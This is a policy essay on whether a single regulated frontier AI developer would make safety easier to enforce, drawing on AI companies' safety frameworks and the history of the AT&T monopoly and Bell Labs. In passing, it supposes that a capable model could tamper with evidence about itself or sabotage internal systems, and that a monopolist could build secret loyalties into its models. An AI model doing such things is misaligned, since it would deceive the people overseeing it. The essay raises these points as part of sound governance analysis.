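# Would a regulated monopoly over frontier AI development make safety easier to enforce?

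## What a regulated monopoly over frontier AI would be, and what enforcing safety involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Under a regulated monopoly, only one organisation would be legally allowed to build these models, and a public supervisor would set rules for its conduct. American telephone and electricity companies operated under similar arrangements for much of the twentieth century, but no country has adopted one for AI. As of December 2026, several companies build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The question is whether a government could enforce safety more easily if there were only one.

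These companies' obligations to the public still rest mostly on their own promises. Even the White House accord that technology leaders signed in September 2026 is voluntary, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. But according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments within two years.

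Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say that rivals limit how careful they can be. Anthropic used to promise to hold the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other firms did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to carrying out the industry-wide list alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while the others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause, though it lowered none of its existing protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI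 first confirmed the change and announced what it was doing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some protections do society much good only if every relevant developer adopts them.

These statements deserve some suspicion, because a company that wants looser rules has an interest in blaming its competitors. The diagnosis doesn't depend on trusting them, though. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to leaving the pace of development to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but agrees with him that commercial rivalry can produce a race to the bottom, in which companies cut back on safety because each fears that the others will get ahead.

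### The arrangement and its neighbours

A regulated monopoly over frontier AI would give one organisation an exclusive franchise, which is a legal grant of the sole right to develop the technology. In return, the organisation would accept a supervisor's rules on conduct, price or safety. The holder could be a private company, a non-profit or a joint venture of today's laboratories. The supervisor could control safety alone or prices as well. The franchise could cover only the training of models, or everything from training to sale. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western work towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work), raises the possibility that many companies adapt the single project's models and compete to sell access to them.

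In the United States, public utility law governs such firms. Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, describes how this law has covered railways, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths who shod horses, as well as water and electricity. Lawmakers wanted reliable service across the whole country, fair prices, and equal treatment of similar customers. Sitaraman does not list protection against catastrophe among their goals, so a regulated monopoly for AI safety would give this law a partly new purpose.

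People often confuse a regulated monopoly with nationalisation. Ackerman (2026) calls for state ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, which could make the government both owner and supervisor. A regulated monopoly keeps those roles separate. A state-owned company can still fit the definition if an independent inspectorate oversees it and can overrule it.

Regulating a few firms under common rules is different from granting a monopoly. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American companies at the frontier and suggest a law that would apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. A new company that passed that threshold would take on legal duties, whereas an exclusive franchise would make its entry illegal.

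Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. Such a firm may end up without rivals even if no law bans them, and it may have no supervisor either. A government could impose a monopoly on frontier AI whether or not it is a natural one, but keeping rivals out would be much harder if costs did not deter them.

### Paying the monopoly

A firm with no competitors can charge high prices, so supervisors of private monopolies usually limit what it may collect. The classic American method is rate-of-return regulation:

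allowed revenue = running costs + (allowed rate × rate base)

Running costs are wages, electricity, taxes and the yearly wear on equipment. The rate base is the investment that the supervisor has approved, minus the wear that customers have already paid for. The allowed rate is the percentage that the firm may earn on the rate base. An AI monopoly with running costs of $20 billion a year, a rate base of $100 billion and an allowed rate of 8% could collect 20 + (0.08 × 100) = $28 billion, of which $8 billion would go to the people who financed it. The supervisor then sets prices that should bring in this sum at the expected level of sales, so the return is lower if sales fall short.

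The important point for safety is how allowed revenue changes when the firm spends more. Suppose it hires $1 billion worth of safety researchers and the supervisor accepts the expense. Allowed revenue rises by $1 billion, so customers pay for the researchers and the return stays at $8 billion. If the firm instead puts $5 billion into a more secure data centre, the rate base grows to $105 billion and the return to $8.4 billion, so the owners gain. A firm with competitors would have to take either sum out of its margin, or raise its prices and risk losing customers. Unfortunately, the owners of the monopoly would gain just as much from a useless data centre if the supervisor approved it.

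### Five enforcement tasks

"Enforcing safety" is a loose phrase for at least five different jobs, and a single developer need not make all of them easier.

The supervisor first has to find the dangerous work. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The governor vetoed it that September. The same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it almost certainly fell below the threshold. It is also unclear whether a training run that fails and restarts counts twice, and whether the computing used to produce artificial training data counts at all.

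A regulator can know where a company develops AI without knowing how it trained a model or what its staff saw go wrong, because the finished model reveals little about either. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside an AI company with employee-like access, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. They would examine training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic has since begun to work with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

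Someone then has to judge what the inspectors find. For example, a developer might want to let a model work throughout its internal systems and argue that the model will not sabotage them. Anthropic wants developers to make strong arguments of this kind, but concedes that they may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Judging these arguments gets harder as AI takes over the research behind them, because a capable enough model could tamper with the evidence about itself.

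Stopping is the task that needs legal force. In June 2026 the American government in effect limited where Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models, and it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and wants a clearly defined procedure in its place. Both interventions concerned release. Outsiders cannot see a training run, so a supervisor would have to do the earlier tasks well before it could halt one.

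All of this achieves little if someone outside the rules can do the same work, so the supervisor must also prevent that. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, gets its abilities and can remove its safeguards. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop attackers backed by leading states. A fast follower, a developer that matches the leaders some months later at much lower cost, may not need to steal anything if it has published research and enough chips.

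### The case for one developer

No country has tried a regulated monopoly over frontier AI, so the arguments on both sides are predictions, and older industries provide evidence only by analogy.

The simplest argument for a monopoly is that it would reduce racing. A company without domestic rivals can spend six extra months on testing without losing customers to a less careful competitor at home. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risk, asked every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. None did, and none could be confident that the others would. A monopoly would remove that worry domestically. Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce racing among Western companies but doubts that the effect would be large, since teams inside one organisation can also race each other and ordinary regulation could restrain several firms.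 Competition with China would remain in either case.

The supervisor would also have only one place to inspect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. By the same reasoning, if there were only one laboratory, the government's few qualified people could all study the same training records, month after month, until they knew them nearly as well as the staff.

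Under an exclusive franchise, any frontier training run by another developer would be illegal. An inspector who found an unfamiliar large run would not have to determine whether the developer had tested it properly, as they would under rules common to all developers. This would make violations easier to prove, but the law would still have to define which runs count as frontier AI, which brings back the problems with computing thresholds.

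Competition law is a less obvious part of the case. Anthropic has said that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily condemn agreements among competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. An effective pause would need firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, which would also prove that an agreement existed. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may also deter milder cooperation, such as joint safety testing and information sharing.

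A sole developer can pause without making an agreement with a competitor, so the problem does not arise. But Felstead also describes a remedy that needs no monopoly, a statute ordering every frontier developer to stop at specified danger levels. This would remove most of the difficulty, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. On this point, a monopoly has an advantage over voluntary coordination but little or none over legislation.

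The last part of the case is that the monopoly's profits are protected. Because nobody else could lawfully offer customers a better model, the imaginary firm would still earn its $8 billion return in a year when it released nothing new, provided that customers kept paying for the models they already had.

### The case against

A supervisor with one firm to watch has nothing to compare it with. If four laboratories can run a certain safety test in a month and a fifth calls the test impossible, the supervisor has reason to doubt the fifth. With a single laboratory, it must take the firm's word or build equal expertise. Every regulator knows less than the firms it oversees about their costs, methods and risks, and competitors help to narrow that gap. They have the skill to recognise malpractice and, as Forethought notes, an incentive to expose it. They may also publish safety research to look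 more responsible than their rivals. Amodei calls this a race to the top. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and that those companies then take an interest in the practice. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible, and a monopoly would remove it.

A monopoly could also become too important to stop. When a supervisor suspends one of five suppliers, customers can move to the other four. If hospitals, banks and the army all depended on one firm, suspending it would be a national emergency, and both the firm and its supervisor would know this. Forethought adds that a government which had centralised development to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the decisive moment, even with a longer lead.

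Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firm it regulates rather than the public. The regulator of a monopoly would depend on one firm for most of its information, and that firm would probably also be the best-paying future employer for its staff. Sitaraman observes that some people attribute all of public utility law to capture, because businesses can benefit from regulation, while others see it as a check on monopoly. Critics already raise the concern about much milder plans. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all proposed outside testing in 2026, which would leave several firms in business, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports fears that even such rules could entrench the biggest companies.

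Monopolies may also stagnate. Forethought expects a centralised project to be more bureaucratic and thinks it could be less inventive. Someone worried about safety might welcome slower progress in AI capabilities, but nothing in the design of a monopoly prevents progress in making AI safe from slowing too.

The most serious objection is that a monopoly could abuse its power. A sole developer could keep its strongest systems for itself, because no competitor would force it to sell them. It could more easily give its models secret loyalties to a particular person or group, because fewer independent experts could detect them. It would probably also work closely with the government, leaving fewer separate centres of power to resist a coup. A charter could forbid the organisation to lobby or invest in the media, and require it to give others access to its models. Forethought doubts that such limits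 would hold once the project had become very powerful, because people can reverse policies, whereas a company with competitors has to sell good products to survive. Largely for this reason, Forethought's best guess is that centralising development would do net harm, though it says it is very uncertain.

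## The Bell telephone monopoly, 1913 to 1984

For most of the twentieth century, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) ran most of the American telephone system. It owned local telephone companies across the country, nearly all the long-distance lines, and Western Electric, which manufactured its equipment. Together they made up the Bell System. Regulators supervised AT&T's prices and conduct, and the company defended its control partly on safety grounds, warning that other firms' equipment would damage the network and endanger its workers. The history of this monopoly therefore bears on whether having a single firm makes safety easier to enforce, although the harms people feared from telephones were not catastrophic.

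### How AT&T came to accept supervision

Alexander Graham Bell's patents gave AT&T its first monopoly. When they began to expire in 1893, independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 AT&T's share had fallen from 95% to 49%, according to Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*. Pai sat on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has regulated interstate telephone service since 1934, and he was arguing against government management of competition. Still, his figures show the market growing quickly without a monopoly. The country had 270,000 telephones in 1894 and about six million in 1907, while AT&T's reported return on investment fell from 46% to 8%.

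Theodore Vail became AT&T's president in 1907 and argued against competition in telephone service. A telephone is more useful the more people it can reach, but customers of one company often couldn't call customers of another, so a shop that wanted to reach everyone had to pay for two lines. Vail wanted a single national system, and he accepted that public regulation would have to replace competition. The company's slogan was "One System, One Policy, Universal Service". Meanwhile, AT&T bought independent telephone companies and about 30% of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company.

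The Justice Department responded with an antitrust suit. On 19 December 1913 an AT&T vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, offered to settle it in a letter now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, AT&T would sell its Western Union shares, stop buying competing telephone companies whenever the federal regulator objected, and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson told his Attorney General he was gratified that AT&T had volunteered "to adjust the business to the conditions of competition".

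He was wrong about the competition. According to *Monopoly Asserted*, part of the online History of Computer Communications, the Attorney General made clear in 1914 that competing local exchanges could combine, and from 1917 AT&T could buy competitors as long as it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. AT&T and the independents used swaps to divide up the territory, and local competition ended in most of the 1,800 or so communities that had it. Pai treats the episode as regulatory capture. At the least, AT&T understood the consequences of its offer much better than the government did.

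The Communications Act of 1934 created the FCC and required interstate charges and practices to be just and reasonable. The Act did not name AT&T as the sole provider, but a company needed the FCC's permission to build a new interstate line, and state regulators usually authorised one local company per area. AT&T's exclusive franchise therefore rested on both state and federal rules. Rossi and Ricks, in *Foreword to Revisiting the Public Utility*, describe such arrangements as a kind of incomplete contract. The firm gets financial stability, which makes it cheaper to raise money, and customers get protection from abuse, but many terms are left to be settled later, which for interstate telephone service was the FCC's job.

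### How much the regulator could see

Congress ordered a special investigation of AT&T in March 1935, and the surviving files, listed in the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, run to 1939. After that, the FCC relied mostly on negotiation. Its staff watched AT&T's earnings and, when they looked high, pressed the company privately for price cuts. Negotiation was much quicker than a formal rate case, which required sworn evidence and cross-examination, but it also meant the FCC seldom had to establish what AT&T's services cost. The FCC did not begin another investigation on that scale until 1965.

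Western Electric's prices were especially hard to check, because AT&T was on both sides of the sale. Suppose Western charged a Bell company $120 for equipment that another manufacturer could have supplied for $100. The extra $20 would enter the rate base and earn a return, and AT&T would also keep Western's profit. A 1956 antitrust settlement limited Western to making equipment for the Bell System, as the reference publisher EBSCO notes, so the FCC could not see what other customers would pay.

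In November 1970 AT&T applied to raise its long-distance prices, and with them its rate of return from 7.5% to 9.5%, according to the FCC's *Petitions filed by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) et al* (1972). The FCC planned to decide on a fair rate of return first, and then to examine AT&T's expenses, its investment and Western Electric's prices. In December 1971 it dropped the second part of the inquiry because it had too few staff even to prepare for the hearings, according to its order, *American Telephone & Telegraph Co., Charges for Domestic Telephone Service* (1971). Commissioner Robert Bartley, who voted for the order, called it "a frank admission that we do not have the minimum capabilities" to carry out the agency's most basic duties.

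The two sides were badly mismatched. Americans had paid the Bell companies more than $17 billion the year before, and Bell had about $40 billion in assets. Nicholas Johnson, a commissioner who voted against the order, doubted that "a handful of professionals" could ever regulate such a company's prices. Investment in the country's telephone plant had also grown from $32 billion to $76 billion in ten years, and the same few staff now had to deal with satellites, computers and new competitors as well.

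Johnson used round numbers to show why the dropped half mattered more. With a rate base of $40 billion, a 7% return and costs of $10 billion, customers would pay 10 + (0.07 × 40) = $12.8 billion. If AT&T's profit rose by a tenth, they would pay about $0.3 billion more. If its costs rose by a tenth, they would pay $1 billion more. Johnson added that nobody could judge even the profit, which the FCC had chosen to study, without knowing what was in the rate base. For instance, Bell included its own estimate of the cost of switching on the telephone when a new tenant moved into a flat, and earned a return on that sum for years.

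The dissenting commissioners put much of the blame for the failure to supervise AT&T on the FCC itself. H. Rex Lee pointed out that Congress had granted all the money that the FCC requested and the White House budget office approved. Johnson complained that the agency had never told Congress what a proper inquiry would cost. The Commission later reversed its decision, and a task force investigated AT&T from January 1974 to February 1976, with separate groups for plant, expenses and Western Electric. The National Archives recorded 259 cubic feet of its papers. More staff did help, but the task force started at least eight years after the FCC first promised, in 1965, to examine these costs. A government that hopes to concentrate its few AI experts on a single developer would have to keep paying for them as the developer grew.

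### The argument that outsiders were dangerous

AT&T's customer contracts restricted attachments to its telephones as early as 1899. Its tariffs, the published terms of service that it filed with regulators, later banned any device that the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. If customers brought their own equipment, nobody would be clearly responsible for keeping everything working, and outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. A badly designed device could also put a hazardous voltage on the line or send a signal strong enough to disturb other people's calls.

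None of this applied very well to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing. About 40,000 were in use in early 1950, alongside more than 35 million Bell telephones. When Bell companies found one, they told the customer to remove it and could cut off service if the customer refused. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) shows that the small manufacturer started the case by complaining to the FCC in December 1948, although popular accounts say that AT&T sued the manufacturer.

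The FCC held hearings in January 1950 and gave its final decision in December 1955. It found that the cup did no physical damage to the network but made speech slightly harder to understand, especially when a customer used it for privacy. The Commission thought this justified the ban. A federal appeals court disagreed in November 1956. The judges observed that a customer could already muffle a call by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that either way only the two people talking were affected. They said customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

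AT&T then changed its tariffs as little as it could. It still banned every device that connected electrically to its network, and customers had to prove that any other device was harmless.

The next challenge came from Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor. His Carterfone, on sale from 1959, was a cradle that held an ordinary telephone handset and passed the sound to and from a two-way radio, so someone in the field could talk to a telephone caller. Bell companies told customers that it was illegal. The hearing took seven days, according to History of Computer Communications, and Carter won in June 1968. The FCC's decision, *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), found that the device did not harm the telephone system. The Commission objected to the tariff because it banned "harmless as well as harmful devices". AT&T could still refuse dangerous equipment and set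 reasonable technical standards, but it could no longer refuse equipment without checking whether it was dangerous.

The telephone companies warned of irreparable harm, although the FCC had left in force clauses that barred customers' equipment from interfering with service. AT&T then allowed customers to connect their own equipment, but only through a protective device supplied by the telephone company, which also controlled the dialling. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds of these devices, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* (CPE stands for customer premises equipment, such as telephones and answering machines). Customers had little reason to buy their own telephones because they had to pay for the protective device as well.

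The FCC asked a fifteen-member panel whether the devices were necessary. The panel included executives from AT&T and its research arm, Bell Labs, and people from computer and office-equipment firms. In its report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (National Academy of Sciences, 1970), the panel agreed with AT&T that uncontrolled connection would harm the network, but found that AT&T's devices were only one way to prevent this. A programme of standards and certification could also prevent it, provided that someone enforced the rules on equipment, installation and maintenance. The panel thought this would work because engineers could specify the possible harms, and the limits needed to prevent them, clearly enough for people with ordinary technical skills to follow.

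In April 1973 the national association of state regulators and seventeen state commissions, using AT&T data, cited 1,523 cases of trouble as evidence that customers' own equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC replied that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies'. The FCC had the better argument, because a list of faults in customers' equipment means little unless you know how often AT&T's own equipment failed.

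In October 1975 the FCC announced a registration programme for telephone equipment. Telephone companies and states challenged it in court, but the Fourth Circuit upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). Once a manufacturer showed that a model met the FCC's specifications, customers could connect that model directly. Unregistered equipment still needed a protective device. The specifications and procedures filled 112 pages. The rules also covered the telephone companies' own equipment, though the FCC exempted nearly everything already in use. AT&T first estimated that the programme would cost it $300 million in the first year, then lowered the estimate to $94 million after the FCC simplified the programme.

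### The record after registration

The most useful evidence is indirect, although accident figures from before and after the change would settle the argument best. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2000) examined rules that guarded against four harms: electrical hazards to telephone workers, damage to telephone company equipment, faults in billing equipment, and worse service for people who were not on the call. It reported a thriving market with lower prices and many new products, including computer modems. The FCC proposed to leave the technical standards to industry bodies and to consider letting manufacturers certify their own products. It was judging its own programme, but it would probably not have proposed this if registered equipment had often damaged the network or hurt people.

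Even so, the danger AT&T warned of may have been real, since equipment had to pass tests before customers could connect it freely. In 1974 Phonemate wanted to sell an answering machine that ran on four batteries. FCC staff assumed that four batteries could do no harm, but the machine had a design mistake that could cause harm in some circumstances. AT&T agreed to supply protective circuitry, and Phonemate put it in every machine. When the FCC consulted the industry in 1999, participants still wanted protection for the network and thought that few, if any, of the technical requirements were unnecessary. Some outside equipment was dangerous, as AT&T had said, but AT&T was wrong that it had to exclude outsiders to deal with the danger.

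For AI, much depends on whether regulators could write similar specifications. Engineers can measure a telephone's voltage and signal strength where it joins the line, but nobody can yet list the dangerous things a frontier model might do and test for all of them in the same way. Certifying several AI developers would therefore be much harder than certifying telephones. A monopoly would not remove this difficulty, because someone would still have to judge whether the monopolist's models were safe.

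The FCC also found that the monopoly had left it with few independent experts. In the 1970s hardly anyone outside the telephone companies knew much about how telephone equipment and the network affected each other, and there seemed to be no private laboratories or standards bodies for testing the equipment. The Commission therefore based its first rules largely on the telephone companies' internal standards. Independent laboratories and standards bodies appeared later, once the market had opened to other manufacturers.

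### Service and the breakup

The Bell monopoly gave the public reliable service and made substantial progress towards two other aims that Sitaraman lists for public utility law, an integrated system and universal access. One company was responsible for a call from end to end, so customers knew whom to blame for a fault. The FCC acknowledged in 2000 that no harmful equipment got onto the network while Western Electric made almost all the equipment. By the 1970s the great majority of households had a telephone, partly because regulators used income from long-distance calls and business equipment to keep the price of basic home service down.

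Competition deserves some of the credit for the spread of telephone service, as independent companies had brought telephones to many small towns before 1907. Cheap home service also didn't depend on a monopoly over equipment. The Fourth Circuit noted that states could subsidize it by charging more for services that faced no competition, or directly from public funds. But the existing subsidies gave state regulators a strong reason to defend AT&T, because they feared that households would have to pay more if businesses bought their switchboards elsewhere.

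By 1974 even some regulators had lost faith in regulation. Bernard Strassburg had run the FCC bureau that supervised AT&T. A few months after he retired, he advised independent equipment manufacturers to look elsewhere for a solution, and competitors were soon filing antitrust suits in record numbers. In November 1974 the Justice Department filed its own, accusing AT&T of using its local networks to keep rivals out of long-distance service and equipment. Microwave radio had sharpened the conflict by letting companies carry long-distance calls without laying cables across the country. In a settlement announced in 1982, AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies but kept its long-distance business and Western Electric. The breakup took effect on 1 January 1984.

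### What one firm made easier

The monopoly helped most with keeping outsiders away. Bell employees came across unauthorised devices on the job, and the company could disconnect the customer. It also had a strong financial motive to look for them. Rossi and Ricks describe a similar argument about American banks by the legal scholar Prasad Krishnamurthy, who suggests that protected profits may have encouraged banks to watch for unregulated competitors. An AI monopoly would have the same motive but less power, because an illegal developer could train a model without using anything the monopoly owned, whereas every telephone had to connect to a telephone company's line. AT&T was also a poor judge of danger, since it acted against a plastic cup as well as equipment that could injure someone.

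The regulated activity was also easy to find, because everyone knew who ran the telephone network. But this did little to help the FCC see inside the company or judge its claims. When the Commission began to register equipment, a Fourth Circuit judge dissented, partly because he saw no reason to include the telephone companies' own devices, which had been on the network for about a hundred years. Those devices may well have been safe, but the FCC had never required them to pass a test like registration, and a long record is less reassuring when a company keeps changing its products, as AI developers do.

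Stopping AT&T was even harder. The FCC could reject a price or strike down a tariff, but it could not suspend a company that the whole country depended on for telephone calls. Even finding judges to hear a case about the company could be difficult. All but one of the Fourth Circuit's active judges had to withdraw from the registration case, reportedly because they owned AT&T shares. The government eventually forced AT&T to break up, but this took more than nine years from the time the Justice Department sued.

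## Bell Labs and what the monopoly did for research

When the government broke up AT&T, many people feared that Bell Labs, the company's research arm, might lose its funding or turn to short-term products. The lab's scientists had invented the transistor and the solar cell, and telephone customers had paid for much of their work. Other people expected the breakup to speed up research, because a firm without competitors has less reason to invent. The disagreement matters for AI because a sole developer would probably also do much of the research on making frontier models safe.

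### How telephone bills paid for science

AT&T and Western Electric set up Bell Labs in 1925 and owned it jointly. The local Bell companies paid AT&T a share of their revenue, and AT&T spent part of this on research. Western Electric paid for the design of new equipment and recovered the cost when it sold the equipment to the local companies. Regulators mostly treated the local companies' payments to AT&T and Western Electric as ordinary costs of telephone service, so customers paid for them through their bills.

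*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Bell System spent 2% to 3% of its revenue on research and development from 1966 to 1982. Bell Labs' staff grew from 6,000 to 15,000 between 1950 and 1965, as the Bell System's operating revenue rose from $3.2 billion to $11 billion.

Rate-of-return regulation gave AT&T little reason to cut this spending, because regulators could eventually make it pass any savings on to customers. AT&T could also wait for results, because no competitor was about to take its customers and it could use any improvement across a national network for decades.

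Nobody knew in 1925 which sciences would be useful for telephones, so Harold Arnold, the first head of research, planned for work in fields as remote as physiology and meteorology, as well as physics and chemistry.

The transistor came out of this kind of research, though it had an obvious use in telephone networks, which relied on vacuum tubes to amplify signals. The tubes used a lot of power and burned out. Bell physicists studied semiconductors, materials whose conductivity engineers can control, partly in the hope of replacing the tubes. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built a working transistor in 1947, and their colleague William Shockley soon designed a better kind. Bell didn't open its first commercial electronic telephone exchange until 1965.

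Information theory took even longer to pay off. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a Bell Labs mathematician, worked out how much information a noisy channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the channel's capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies it carries, in hertz, and S/N is the signal's power divided by the noise's power. A telephone line with a range of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise has a capacity of 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon proved that at any speed below C, a suitable code can make errors as rare as you like. He did not show how to build a practical one, and engineers only got close to his limit in the 1990s. A company that had to justify each project by the next year's sales would probably not have paid for this research.

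These successes don't prove that good research needs a monopoly. Bell Labs employed about 1% of all American scientists and engineers in 1950, including four future winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, so one would expect it to produce a great deal. AT&T also left many inventions unused. An FCC investigation in the 1930s found that the company owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions they covered.

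### The 1956 decree

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Defense Department objected, because it relied on Bell Labs for military research and on the Bell System to run Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The Attorney General eventually invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In 1954 AT&T offered to license its patents.

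The two sides settled on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both accept. AT&T kept Western Electric. In return, it had to license all its existing patents free of charge and later ones for a reasonable fee, and it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA were the only companies that could not claim the free licences, because they already exchanged patents with Bell. The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. About 58% of them were mainly useful outside telephone equipment, in industries where Bell did not compete.

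In the published version of their paper, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) conclude that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In the 2017 version, they counted how often other companies cited Bell's patents, since a patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents owned by others, each of which matched a Bell patent in year, technical class and number of citations before 1949.

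Bell's patents and the comparison patents received citations at almost the same rate until 1954. Bell's began to receive more in 1955, by which time news of the likely settlement was getting out. From 1955 to 1960, the average Bell patent received 0.020 more citations a year than expected from the comparison patents, a 17% increase over the roughly 0.115 it would have received without the decree. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, other companies made nearly 1,000 additional citations.

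Watzinger and colleagues value the extra inventions at up to $5.7 billion, but this assumes that none of them would have existed without the decree. Citations are also an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them. The main result is more convincing because the three companies that could not claim free licences, and a fourth that already shared patents with Bell, did not start citing Bell more often. If Bell's technology had simply become more popular, these companies should have cited it more too.

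Most of the increase came from small, young companies and individual inventors, whose citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for everyone else. Bell built on its own patents a little less, but the loss was smaller than the gain elsewhere. It continued to patent at close to the expected rate and shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business it was still allowed to pursue.

In telephone equipment, where the government had wanted to help competitors, the economists found no increase in citations. A manufacturer could now use Bell's patents for free, but the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other firms' telephones. Compulsory licensing worked better against Xerox, whose Japanese competitors had customers they could sell to. Xerox had to license its copier patents in 1975, and Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*,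 finds that this increased innovation within the copier industry itself, mainly because the Japanese firms developed smaller desktop machines.

Bell had started licensing the transistor even earlier. With the lawsuit pending, its managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices. In April 1952 they invited more than 100 people from 40 companies to a nine-day course on the technology, which included a visit to a transistor factory. Thirty companies then bought licences on standard terms, each paying $25,000 in advance. Citations of Bell's transistor-related patents rose by about half from 1953, and the switch to free licences in 1956 made little further difference. This suggests that access and instruction mattered more than the fee, although the size of the effect is uncertain because few inventions are comparable to the transistor.

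Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later counted the 1949 lawsuit among the most important events in the history of the commercial semiconductor industry. But the lawsuit was probably not AT&T's only reason for sharing transistor technology. Jack Morton, who led Bell's effort to manufacture transistors, wanted other companies to have it so that Bell could benefit from their improvements.

### Research after the breakup

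The 1956 decree left the monopoly in place, so it can't show how much the monopoly itself held research back. The 1984 breakup is a better test. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) studies it using the Patent Office's technical subclasses, each of which contains many narrower groups. The paper compares 232 groups in which Bell had received at least five patents between 1965 and 1974 with 6,144 other groups in the same 75 subclasses.

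Patenting by American inventors followed nearly the same trend in Bell's fields and the comparison fields until AT&T agreed to the breakup in 1982. From then until 1990, Bell's fields produced 19% more patents than expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 14.2 extra patents a year in each subclass and 1,065 in total. About half came from companies that already held patents in the same subclass, so there seem to have been capable firms waiting for a chance to sell. Inventors also tried a wider range of approaches, with the number of narrow technical categories that had at least one new patent rising 7% relative to the comparison groups.

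Watzinger and Schnitzer estimate that Bell's successor companies filed about 107 fewer patents a year than an intact Bell would have, a shortfall equal to 24% of Bell's earlier average. They based this on a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric, whose combined patenting had closely matched Bell's up to 1981. But by a similar comparison, the successors produced about 16 more highly cited patents a year than an intact Bell would have. IBM and Kodak are imperfect stand-ins for a telephone company, so these figures are less certain than the increase across the whole field.

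Software also became easier to patent in the early 1980s, and the FCC loosened its rules on data services. When Watzinger and Schnitzer left out software and data patents, the increase was still 16%. Research spending by other telecommunications companies also rose, from about 4% of sales to about 6%, so they were not just filing more patents for the same amount of work.

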